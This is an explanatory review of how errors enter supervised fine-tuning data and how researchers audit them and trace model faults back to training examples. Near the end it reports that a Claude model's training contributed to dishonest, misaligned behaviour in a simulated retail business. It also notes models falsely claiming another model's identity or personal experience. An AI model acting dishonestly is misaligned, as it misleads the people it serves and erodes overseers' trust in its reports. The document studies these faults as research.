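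An error rate can nearly double when it is calculated per solution instead of per test. Wu and colleagues tried their method of choosing solutions on 500 existing contest problems with trusted tests. They report an error rate of 7.85%, the share of individual tests that the chosen solutions failed. Programming contests normally reject a solution that fails any test, and by that standard 15% of the solutions were wrong.

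### What a sample can miss

Small samples give imprecise rates. For the clinician who rejected ten of 60 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 28%. The uncertainty is greater in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), where a model judged 11 to 16 of 40 answers about studying abroad wrong.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval for the error rate but can still miss a cluster of errors. If 300 demonstrations in a dataset of a million all use the same wrong method for percentage changes, a random sample of 200 has only a 6% chance of including one of them, and a single wrong answer would look like an isolated mistake. The model trains on all 300, which may be most of the dataset's examples of such questions.

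Sampling by subject helps only if the subjects are narrow enough. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for the Tajik language, reports an audit of several hundred of its 40,000 model-generated examples, chosen in proportion to subject. This ensures that history and mathematics both appear, but could still miss one type of question within mathematics. The team corrected or removed the faulty examples it found, which does not fix similar faults outside the sample.

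Some questions in open-rs looked trivial but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution, and almost all of these had wrong reference answers. *RREDCoT* suggests that the wrong answers may explain why the questions were difficult for models to learn. An average error rate for the whole dataset would hide this concentration, so auditors should look for patterns in the errors. The logic puzzles raise a related problem, since one faulty program can produce any number of faulty puzzles. The share of faulty puzzles in the training data therefore depends on how many puzzles each program contributes.

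An audit can also go out of date once the team acts on it. Wu and colleagues found that 94% of the wrong test outputs in their sample had the same cause, and they added a filter for it before building the final dataset. The final test outputs should therefore be more accurate than the ones they audited.

### Where model judges fail

Clinicians would need years to read half a million medical answers, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also used two language models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, as judges. They first compared the models with the clinician on the same 60 items. Each model found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations.

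The models did better at identifying items that the clinician had rejected for any reason. Gemini caught nine of the ten and Gemma caught eight, but Gemini also flagged 17 of the 50 items that the clinician had accepted, and Gemma flagged 11.

On samples from the later corpus, Gemini flagged 12.2% of items and Gemma 9.7%. They differed more on one component, a set of invented patient cases, where Gemini flagged 24% and Gemma 9%. These results don't establish that the repairs lowered the error rate from the clinician's figure of 16.7%, because the models miss errors and flag correct items at rates that could easily account for the difference.

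Model judges can be much more accurate on other material. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a GPT model checked reasoning for mistakes. A human inspector confirmed that all 180 responses the model flagged contained a wrong step. Of 30 responses it passed, 29 were free of errors and one was ambiguous. The inspector could see which step the model had flagged, which may have made agreement more likely. The task may also be easier, because a judge can often check a deduction from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to notice a wrong drug dose.

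Running code gives a judge firmer evidence. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two families of models examined each other's evidence on 374 tasks, mostly because they had disagreed or been unsure, and cleared 171 of them. A model must still judge whether an alternative repair is reasonable. The audit also clears, without running any code, every test that neither family finds suspicious, so errors that both families overlook remain.

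### Why wrong answers pass automatic checks

Automatic checks can filter millions of demonstrations, but many of these checks test something easier to measure than truth. Wu and colleagues required every candidate solution to contain complete reasoning and valid Python code. A solution can meet both requirements and still give the wrong answer, so they also ran several solutions to each problem and took the most common output as correct.

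Most of the faults in these outputs came from problems that asked for a function without specifying what the program should print. The expected output for these problems was blank, presumably because most candidate solutions printed nothing and the blank won the vote. As with the chess players rated 1500, a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters share.

Tests written by a model have a similar weakness. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) describes a coding dataset in which a model wrote ten tests for each solution. Many solutions passed all ten, which the paper attributes to self-consistency bias, a model's tendency to treat its own solutions as correct. Many others failed all ten, and the paper attributes some of these failures to incorrect tests.

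Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues kept a multiple-choice item if the teacher reached the recorded answer in at least one of eight attempts. For two of their datasets, the same model had also generated the recorded answers, so any error it made consistently would pass the check. The check is also lenient, because a random guesser choosing among four options would match the recorded answer at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The teacher is far more accurate than a random guesser, but on questions it cannot answer reliably, a lucky match could add a faulty explanation to the training data.

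A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps solutions with false steps, as long as the answer is right. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a filter in OpenThoughts, a dataset of 114,000 reasoning examples, whose makers used GPT-4o-mini to discard maths solutions with wrong answers.

Faulty reasoning may often lead to a correct answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines reasoning by QwQ and DeepSeek R1, the models that wrote much of the data for Olmo 3. Generally, more than 80% of the faulty steps led to no conclusion, and more than 30% of those that led to an answer led to a correct one. Faulty reasoning is especially likely to reach the right answer on multiple-choice questions, because a model can write down a molecule incorrectly and still pick the right option. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem in medical reasoning, where a false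 claim about a wrong option need not affect the choice of the right one.

Even an accurate filter can let errors accumulate. *QUEST* (2026), which trains models to carry out research tasks, had people check 110 verdicts by automatic graders. Only two were mistaken, both because the grader accepted a wrong answer. A developer can replace a good answer that the filter rejects, but a wrong answer that it accepts enters the training data.

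## Audits of human-written demonstrations

A developer who distrusts model-generated answers can pay people to write them instead, but few researchers have checked how much this reduces errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), which classifies mistakes from published corrections, notes that little research directly addresses the factual errors people make. The most detailed audits of human-written answers examined an older kind of data, in which crowd workers chatted about a text on their screens. The auditors found unsupported statements in most of the answers.

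### Conversations about a supplied text

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three English datasets with a total of about 453,000 training answers. In Wizard of Wikipedia, a "wizard" sees a short Wikipedia passage and uses it to tell an "apprentice" about a subject. In CMU-DoG, workers discuss a film using a Wikipedia section about it, and some try to persuade their partner to watch the film. TopicalChat covers many subjects and supplies facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

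Two annotators with a background in linguistics sorted 200 random training answers from each dataset into five classes: supported by the passage, unsupported, partly unsupported, generic (such as "Sounds good") and uncooperative (consistent with the passage but not fitting the conversation). An answer counted as unsupported if the passage alone could not confirm it, even if it was true. The annotators agreed closely, with agreement scores between 0.83 and 0.89 out of 1.

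In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of the answers were entirely unsupported and another 42.3% were partly unsupported, or 62% combined. The combined figures were 66.5% for CMU-DoG and 63.9% for TopicalChat. Four crowd workers, chosen through a test and a trial round, then labelled 4,000 answers from Wizard of Wikipedia and judged 74.4% of them entirely or partly unsupported.

These rates count unsupported answers, which are not necessarily false. More than half of the unsupported answers in each dataset expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. One wizard, given a passage about time-travel stories, named a favourite example from Harry Potter. Such remarks are normal in conversation. Without them, unsupported answers would make up roughly a quarter to a third of all answers, and some of those add true facts that the worker already knew. Dziri and colleagues did not measure how many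 of the added facts were false.

Personal remarks can be bad demonstrations because they become false when a model repeats them. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 answered a question about cinematography by saying it was studying the subject and had practised photography for over 15 years.

The team fine-tuned three models on each dataset, and the same two annotators judged 200 answers from each. GPT-2 received only the passage and the conversation so far. DoHA had a separate mechanism for attending to the passage, and CTRL was GPT-2 with added markers that steered it towards objective, supported answers. The table gives the share of answers with unsupported content.

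| Who or what answered | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify the hallucinations in their data. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, which hallucinated at a rate at least 15 percentage points above the human rate on every dataset. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of entirely unsupported answers rose from 19.7% to 66%. DoHA's increase is clear only on TopicalChat. With samples of 200, its differences on the other two datasets could be due to chance. CTRL stayed close to the human rate on two datasets and fell well below it on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its answers there were uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the passage without replying to what the apprentice said.

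Sampling may explain some of the amplification. All three models used nucleus sampling, which in this case kept only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 60%. Like a low temperature, this tends to favour whatever is most common in the data, and most answers in these datasets had unsupported content. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including early errors that lead to further ones and habits from pretraining, but did not test them. Running the same models with several sampling settings would help to separate these explanations.

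Two years earlier, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had found a similar problem in XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries (*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, 2020). Of 500 human-written summaries, 76.9% contained something that the article did not support. Most of these additions were background knowledge, because each summary was the journalist's introductory sentence to the article. The team presumed that the journalists' additions were true. Models trained on XSum also added background, but more than 90% of even the best model's hallucinations were false.

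### Dolly and other assistant data

Wizard of Wikipedia and XSum predate modern assistants. Dolly, from the software company Databricks, is an early dataset made for an assistant. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that the company asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose. They produced about 15,000 demonstrations. Databricks later removed entries in which the answer merely repeated the instruction.

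In *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, He, Garg and Mueller checked the Dolly dataset with a tool that their company, Cleanlab, sells for this purpose. The tool uses a language model to score how trustworthy each answer is. One low-scoring answer names Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, and another lists border collies as birds. A third picks a man born in 1960 as the eldest of four people named Liebers, although the supplied text lists another born in 1958. Some prompts were incomplete, such as an instruction to sort superheroes whose names appeared only in the answer.

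These examples show that Dolly contains errors, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because He and colleagues took them from the bottom of the ranking. They reported no error rate, and no published audit appears to give one for Dolly or for OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant conversations written by volunteers. Das and colleagues used Dolly for comparison in their study of model-generated data, but they checked only model-generated examples by hand.

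### Human judgements in safety data

Auditors have paid more attention to safety data, where people often judge answers instead of writing them. For Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, crowd workers wrote prompts and chose between two answers from language models. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the chosen answers before preference tuning, so a poorly chosen answer can become a demonstration.

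In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that workers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused a harmful request or explained what was wrong with it. In 44.5%, the model gave no useful answer, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

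A worker who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers has followed the instructions correctly. The mistake is made by a developer who later treats the chosen answer as a good one. The definition of "acceptable" is also narrow, because some prompts were innocent. One asked whether time flows only forward, and a good reply to that would contain neither a refusal nor a warning.

The highest error rate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) has a similar problem. They built 11 datasets from existing collections of online comments and chatbot conversations with safety labels. Their algorithm flags a label as wrong when most texts with similar meanings have a different one. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, ranging from about 2% for obscene comments to 15% for Anthropic's harmlessness data. The Anthropic data came in pairs of conversations, which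 the team split, labelling one "harmless" and the other "harmful" even if both were harmful. Some of the 15% therefore comes from this conversion rather than from the workers' choices.

The team also had people recheck 2,000 labels from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments. Half were labels that the algorithm had flagged for toxicity, and the other half were a random sample of those it had not. The reviewers found 415 errors among the 1,000 flagged labels and 189 among the 1,000 unflagged ones. Since the algorithm flagged only 4.82% of all the toxicity labels, these results imply an error rate of about 20% for the whole dataset:

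$$0.0482 \times 0.415 + 0.9518 \times 0.189 \approx 0.20$$

This is about four times the rate from the algorithm alone, which by the same calculation finds about a tenth of the errors. However, the reviewers' judgements may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if about 30% of the original annotators had called it toxic, so a reviewer who agreed with the other 70% would have recorded an error.

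### Why people write or choose bad answers

Annotators paid a fixed sum per task have a reason to hurry. The technology company Jigsaw spent 1.5 cents on each judgement for Civil Comments, which leaves little reward for reading a comment twice. Haste might also explain the mistake about the eldest Liebers, since the writer had all the birth years on the screen. None of these audits compared error rates with time spent, so this explanation is untested.

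Other mistakes suggest that the writer didn't know the answer. Dolly's writers were employees of a software company, and the dataset includes questions about geography, history and public holidays. A writer who believes that Rio de Janeiro is Brazil's capital will not notice the error when rereading, so extra time would help only if the writer used it to look up the answer.

Vague instructions can also cause systematic errors when thousands of workers respond to them in the same way, however careful each worker is. Databricks gave its employees a brief description of each task and kept the guidelines "succinct by design". Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined to encourage variety, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that workers' attempts to provoke harmful answers ranged in topic from alphabet soup to violent crime. Dziri and colleagues point out that the workers in their datasets had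 little incentive to stick to the passage.

Some apparent errors are genuine disagreements. The Cleanlab tool gave one of its lowest scores to an answer in Dolly that credits the Brazilian inventor Alberto Santos-Dumont with the aeroplane. He et al. give the Wright brothers as the correct answer because they flew in 1903, three years before Santos-Dumont, but many Brazilians would defend the original answer. The tool also rejected 10 January as the date on which "the world" celebrates Hindi Diwas, in favour of 14 September. India celebrates Hindi Diwas on 14 September, but World Hindi Day is on 10 January, so the writer may well have been right. Methods that weight annotators by reliability can make this problem worse if they treat every departure from the majority as a mistake.

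### When people use AI to write the answers

A dataset collected from paid workers may still contain model-generated answers. In June 2023, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers received a dollar for each medical abstract they summarised in about 100 words. The instructions did not mention AI.

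To detect language model use, the team trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that people had written for a 2019 study. It was 99% accurate on test examples. The team then applied it to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It attributed 21 of them to a language model at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 at a threshold of 98%, so the team estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the summaries.

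Records of the workers' typing support the estimate. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. Thirteen others involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of these as model-written even at the stricter threshold. The sample is small, though, and ChatGPT summarises text easily, so the estimate may not apply to other work.

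A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), found a similar rate. It estimated that about a third of 168 workers on another website, Prolific, used a language model for the same kind of task. The researchers then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of preventing this. An estimated 27.6% used a model when there were no restrictions, compared with 15.9% in a group that was directly asked not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable. Of 31 who had almost certainly used a model, judging by their speed or by stray text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

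Using AI did not necessarily make the summaries worse. The summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the others. They were also more alike, and contractors who consult the same chatbot may make the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove.

Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Two of the contractors said people had been fired for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

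According to the internal documents, reviewers should also look for patterns such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and should not use AI detection tools, which the documents describe as unreliable. Cox describes contractors writing answers, but much of the work is rating ChatGPT's answers or reviewing other contractors. The report establishes that some contractors use AI, but it doesn't give the share of work affected or an error rate. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose, which would corrupt the data without any use of AI.

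### Comparing people with models

The available error rates do not show whether people or models write more accurate demonstrations, and the rates for model-written text vary widely. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors found factual errors in five of 3,617 messages (about 0.1%) drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. This is far below the rate for the answers about studying abroad in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*. A tutor's message may only ask a pupil to explain a step, while advice about a foreign university can contain a dozen checkable facts.

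In a fair comparison, people and a current model would answer the same prompts, and auditors would check the answers without knowing who wrote them. The closest published evidence comes from Maynez and colleagues, who found that 7.4% of human summaries of 500 BBC articles misrepresented information in the article, compared with 17–20% of summaries of the same articles from four models. Those models date from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than the teacher models that write demonstrations today.

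Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on 10,000 examples from each of several datasets. The version trained on Dolly's human-written answers matched the reference answers better than the one trained on AlpacaDataCleaned in one test, but did worse in another. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so neither result isolates the effect of errors.

Human-written demonstrations may still have an advantage over those from a single teacher model, because thousands of writers are less likely to repeat one wrong method. This advantage disappears if the writers follow the same misleading instructions or consult the same chatbot. Developers who pay for human-written data would therefore need to check how the writers produced their answers as well as whether the answers are correct.

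## Tracing an assistant's mistakes and habits back to its training examples

Auditors who find errors in a dataset do not know which of them will affect a trained model. Other researchers start from something a model does wrong and search its training examples for the source. They have found close matches for several faults, including blank replies and false claims about health insurance. The matching examples may not be the cause, because the model might have made the same mistake without them. Retraining the model on changed data gives the firmest evidence, but only some of these researchers have done this.

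### Two faults with a likely source

T0, a research model from 2021, was trained on the Public Pool of Prompts, a collection of datasets converted into prompts using templates. One template asks whether two questions have the same meaning, yes or no. A mistake in the data left the answer blank in every example made with this template. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave T0 prompts with the same wording, it always returned an empty string.

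Theory predicts that a model will reproduce an error when every training answer to a recognisable kind of prompt contains it. If a model gives empty answers to yes/no questions after such training, coincidence is unlikely, since the model has little other reason to answer that way.

The same researchers found a case in which faulty answers had almost no effect. They trained two copies of a three-billion-parameter model on 6,985 examples from 117 tasks. For the first copy, about 8% of the answers were faulty, all from the 17 faulty tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. For the second, they replaced these with corrected examples. On tasks outside the training data, the two copies scored 35.7% and 35.9% for overlap with the reference answers. The first copy even correctly answered some training prompts for which it had seen wrong answers, although the researchers do not report how often.

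An average over many tasks could easily hide a fault like T0's, which affects a single wording. The model's correct answers to the mislabelled prompts are harder to explain, because these errors were systematic too. The reason may be that each task supplied at most 64 examples, whereas a template in the Public Pool of Prompts usually covers a whole dataset. What the model had learned from pretraining and the other 100 tasks may have outweighed so few wrong answers.

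The study-abroad adviser in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* made factual errors. Its 2,274 training conversations came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, which answered questions made by filling templates with randomly chosen countries, degrees and funding sources. Some combinations made no sense, such as a data science master's at Harvard Medical School. Scripts looked for duplicates and confirmed that every conversation had the right format, but nothing checked the facts.

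The author fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these conversations and compared it with the original on 50 new questions. A judge model, which was not told which model wrote each answer, preferred the original on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned version on 18%, and rated the rest as ties. Where the judge's accuracy scores differed, the author checked the most sensitive answers against official sources. The fine-tuned model had made four confident errors, and the original had made none on the same questions.

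| Error by the fine-tuned model | Closest error in its training answers |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Stanford offers a "Bachelor of Medicine", with these admission steps | Oxford offers a "Bachelor of Medicine", with these entry requirements |
| Named scholarships, apparently invented, for Brazilians studying in Bangladesh | Commonwealth Scholarships are open to Brazil, which is not in the Commonwealth |
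| Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general graduate admissions test | Invented requirements for the nonexistent data science degree at Harvard Medical School |

The Medicare match is the closest. Both answers wrongly assume that students qualify by living in Australia for long enough, though the waiting periods differ. The two Harvard errors share little beyond the school and an invented requirement.

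Loose matches are weak evidence when errors are this common. The author estimated from the sample of 40 that 28–40% of the dataset's answers are faulty. That would be well over a thousand answers, so anyone looking for an error of roughly the right type would probably find one. The comparison with the original model is more persuasive, because both models received the same prompts and only the fine-tuned one made these mistakes. The original declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model on one, so greater caution doesn't explain the difference.

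The study has one author, one training run and one judge model. The same family of models judged both the adviser and the training answers, and no human scored the answers. The author concludes that the data are enough to explain the errors, but does not rule out a contribution from the training method and proposes a test for it. If the adviser is worse than the original only on questions whose closest training examples are wrong, the data caused the errors. If it is also worse where those examples are right, something else about the training is making it worse.

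A developer could easily have missed the problem. The models' answers were scored automatically by their similarity to Gemini's answers to the test questions. Gemini's answers contained the same kind of errors, so the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original by imitating them more closely.

### Length and style

Models can also pick up the form of their demonstrations, even when the facts are right. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small assistants on recent facts from biomedical articles and technical documents. They trained each assistant separately on 9,600 questions and answers from each field. These answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the assistants' answers to general requests had averaged about 340 before this training.

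After training, the assistants gave much shorter answers to requests unrelated to either field. The table shows averages over the six combinations of assistant and field.

| Test | Median words before | Median words after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 190 | 20 | −44.9 |
| Mathematics | 242 | 42 | −28.0 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 122 | 54 | −36.0 |
| Programming | 46 | 23 | −30.5 |
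| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | – | – | −0.4 |

For MMLU, the model did not have to write anything, because the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the listed options. The small change on MMLU suggests that the assistants had kept most of their knowledge but had stopped using it in the way the other tests required. In one of those tests, a user asks for an all-lowercase letter encouraging a friend to vote. The original assistant wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned one wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is too short for a letter and starts with a capital.

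The shortness of the answers explains only part of their failure. Accuracy fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by at least 55 points on instructions about structure or specific content, such as a required opening. In mathematics, an assistant that answers immediately also skips the intermediate steps that help it reach the right result.

Two variations on the training help identify the cause. In one, the original assistant rewrote the demonstrated answers in its own words before the training. This reduced the average loss over the five tests from 28.1 points to 11.5, although the assistants learned somewhat fewer of the new facts. In the other, Shi and colleagues had the original assistant answer 9,600 general requests, and during the training they penalised the new version for departing from the original's token probabilities on those answers. The average loss fell to 2.4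 points, and the assistants learned the new facts about as well as before. The assistants could therefore learn the facts without most of the damage, and the form of the demonstrations seems to have caused much of it.

Demonstrations can also be too long. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on LIMA, a set of 1,000 demonstrations that includes many long, expert answers from internet forums. The model learned to give long answers even on subjects it had little information about. When asked what Einstein worked on after general relativity, it began with a genuine paper, then listed invented titles such as "On the Quantum Theory of the Silver Atom".

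To test whether the length was responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and retrained the model on them. Four experts then compared the two versions. In 32.5% of comparisons, only the original version invented facts while prolonging its answer. In another 18%, only the original version got the central facts wrong. None of the five categories the experts chose from covered cases where only the retrained version invented something, so these figures may overstate the benefit. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 also rated the retrained model as more factual and more helpful, though less thorough.

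The two studies do not identify one ideal length for demonstrations. Long demonstrations teach a model to keep writing, which is harmless if it has more information to give but otherwise leads it to make things up. Short ones teach it to stop early, even when the user wants a letter or a worked solution.

### Errors borrowed from correct examples

Some of the fabrications in the Llama 2 experiments had a more specific source. One model gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest. Its training data included an answer about Spokane, a city nicknamed Hooptown U.S.A. that hosts the world's largest basketball tournament, and another about the smallest atom. A second model warned that people who pirate video games end up on the sex offender registry. The likely source is an answer about babysitting licences, which people with a record of sex crimes cannot get.

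Ghosh and colleagues looked systematically for wrong phrases that models had borrowed from their training examples. Four experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or did not address the question. A text search found about 72% of these phrases in the training data. The experts then read the examples in which the phrases occurred, and judged that 87% of 1,000 phrases had come from an example about a related idea, as "longest" is related to "largest".

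Some of these matches could be accidental, because common phrases turn up in any large collection of text. The researchers also trained models on the same data with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of new ones. The experts traced only 13.9% of 500 false phrases from the LoRA models to the data. If they applied the same standard to both, chance alone cannot explain the 87%. That figure is still based on the experts' judgement of where each phrase came from, and doesn't measure what happens when the example is missing.

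LoRA does not reliably prevent a model from learning errors, since the study-abroad adviser learned them even though it was trained with LoRA. Its training used a learning rate four times as high and twice as many dimensions in the added weights, which may have let it absorb more of the content. Shi and colleagues found that LoRA halved the average drop in scores on general tests, but the assistants learned only a third as many new facts.

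Fact-checking the demonstrations would not prevent this kind of error, because the answers about Spokane and babysitting contained no factual errors. The model went wrong by reusing their words to answer a different question.

### Models that claim another model's identity

A model's name is easier to trace than most phrases. Meta kept answers that revealed their author out of Muse Glimmer's training data. *AuditBench*, which trained Llama models to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, took a similar precaution. It had a language model rewrite some of the training answers, with instructions to remove statements such as "I'm actually Claude".

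In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that DeepSeek-V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. This is good evidence that its training data contained text from ChatGPT, but not that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT as a teacher. People had by then posted many ChatGPT conversations on the web, and a model could learn the name from them during pretraining. Someone with access to the data could test this by fine-tuning the same base model with and without the answers that name ChatGPT. If both versions claim to be ChatGPT, the habit probably came from pretraining.

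### Calculating which examples contributed

Searching the training examples for text works only when a fault has distinctive wording. Attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, even if the example and the output share no phrases.

The simplest methods use gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on an example moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient for a training example $z$, and $g(w)$ the gradient for the wrong output $w$ that a researcher wants to explain. A step of size $\eta$ on the example changes the loss on the wrong output by about

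$$\Delta L(w) \approx -\eta \, g(w) \cdot g(z)$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is positive, training on the example reduced the loss on the wrong output and so made that output more likely. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these dot products at several points during training and ranks the examples by their totals.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, address a different question: how would the model change if the example had never been in the data? For $n$ training examples, the loss on the wrong output would change by about

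$$L_{-z}(w) - L(w) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g(w)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

A positive result means leaving out the example would make the wrong output less likely. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Where it curves sharply, removing one example changes the weights little, because moving them would raise the loss on the other examples. For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes training has reached the lowest possible loss, whereas SFT usually stops after a few epochs.

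Both methods tend to confuse the subject of an answer with its error. Most of the words in a false answer about Medicare would also appear in a true one, so a correct example about Australian health insurance makes the false answer more likely too. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2023), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, deal with this by having a person correct the output first. They then look for examples that favour the wrong version over the corrected one. In terms of gradients, with $c$ as the corrected output, the basic comparison is

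$$\big(g(w) - g(c)\big) \cdot g(z)$$

The example below, with invented numbers, shows why this helps. It lists how much training on each answer raises the log-probability of the wrong output and of the corrected one.

| Training answer | Wrong output | Corrected output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students can join Medicare after 12 months | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Students cannot join Medicare and must buy private cover | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
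| How to apply for a German visa | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The false answer and the true one look almost equally responsible in the first column alone. The difference separates them because it cancels out the words they share.

Ladhak and colleagues tested their method on datasets with known errors, where its rankings had an average precision of 0.93 out of 1, far above earlier methods. They also used it to clean real data before retraining, which reduced invented names and other entities in news summaries by 70% and errors of meaning in another text-generation task by 55%. The retraining result matters more than the precision score because it shows that the removed examples had been causing errors.

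The method requires someone who knows the right answer. It is easier to judge a summary, which can be checked against its source article, than medical advice. Methods that consider one example at a time can underestimate errors that occur many times. If a researcher removed one blank answer from T0's training data, the others would still teach the model to return nothing. Each would receive a low score, even though together they cause the fault. Researchers therefore need to group similar examples and test the effect of removing each group.

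### Testing a suspected cause by retraining

The clearest example of a full investigation is the one into the stray user messages in *AuditBench*. The team had a language model scan 11,060 records of conversations with the trained models for any behaviour the team had not planted. Stray messages appeared in 2,240 records (20.3%), and 2,235 of those came from models trained with KTO, a form of preference training. The team therefore searched the KTO data and found the bug there, only among the answers marked as desirable.

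The team measured the fall from 66.3% to 0.6% by sampling 200 responses to each of 20 prompts from the worst-affected model, before and after correcting the data and retraining. On inspection, the remaining cases were false alarms. Neither the original Llama model nor a comparable model trained with SFT showed the fault, but the SFT data did not contain the bug, so the comparison does not show whether SFT would have copied it as readily.

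Models retrained on the corrected data still sometimes made up details they had no basis for, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4. The researchers attributed this to narrow fine-tuning in general. Without the retraining, they could not have separated these inventions from the effects of the bug.

A fault that matches the training data may still have another cause. The base model may already have had the fault, which a developer can check by giving it the same prompts. The teacher and the student may both have learned a misconception from the web. Fine-tuning may also cause faults regardless of what the examples contain, for instance by encouraging a model to answer more confidently. Finding no match is not conclusive either. A model can produce false statements that appear nowhere in its data, and it can hallucinate more often than the people it imitates, as Dziri and colleagues found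 with dialogue models.

Retraining with only the faulty answers changed can rule out most of these explanations. Replacing those answers with correct ones is better than deleting them, because deletion also removes whatever else the examples taught. If deletion is the only option, training a second model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead shows the effect of having less data. Rare faults also require several runs with different random seeds, because two models trained on identical data can differ in a handful of answers.

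Developers of large commercial models seldom publish such a comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting manipulation by other AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misconduct in a simulated retail business.

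Anthropic does not say in this account whether the training used demonstrations or reinforcement learning. It introduces the case as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment, and uses the same term when describing the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely, so the case is weak evidence about errors in demonstrations. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of this training, although Anthropic may have internal experiments that do.

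Removing the training also made Opus 4.8 less successful in business than Opus 4.7 in the same simulation, because it fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic is now working on training that would restore these skills without the dishonesty.

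## Experiments that add wrong answers on purpose

An experimenter can replace correct answers in the demonstration data with wrong ones and train a separate model at each error rate. Such experiments measure how quickly accuracy falls as the error rate rises, and which errors do the most harm.

### Five error rates in one dataset

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) introduces FACO, a dataset of about 20,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. Most are multiple-choice questions from existing collections on school science, common sense and reasoning. For these, ChatGPT wrote one explanation for the correct option and another for a wrong option chosen at random. It rewrote any false explanation that mentioned the correct answer. The programming tasks have no options, so their wrong answers are solutions to other tasks.

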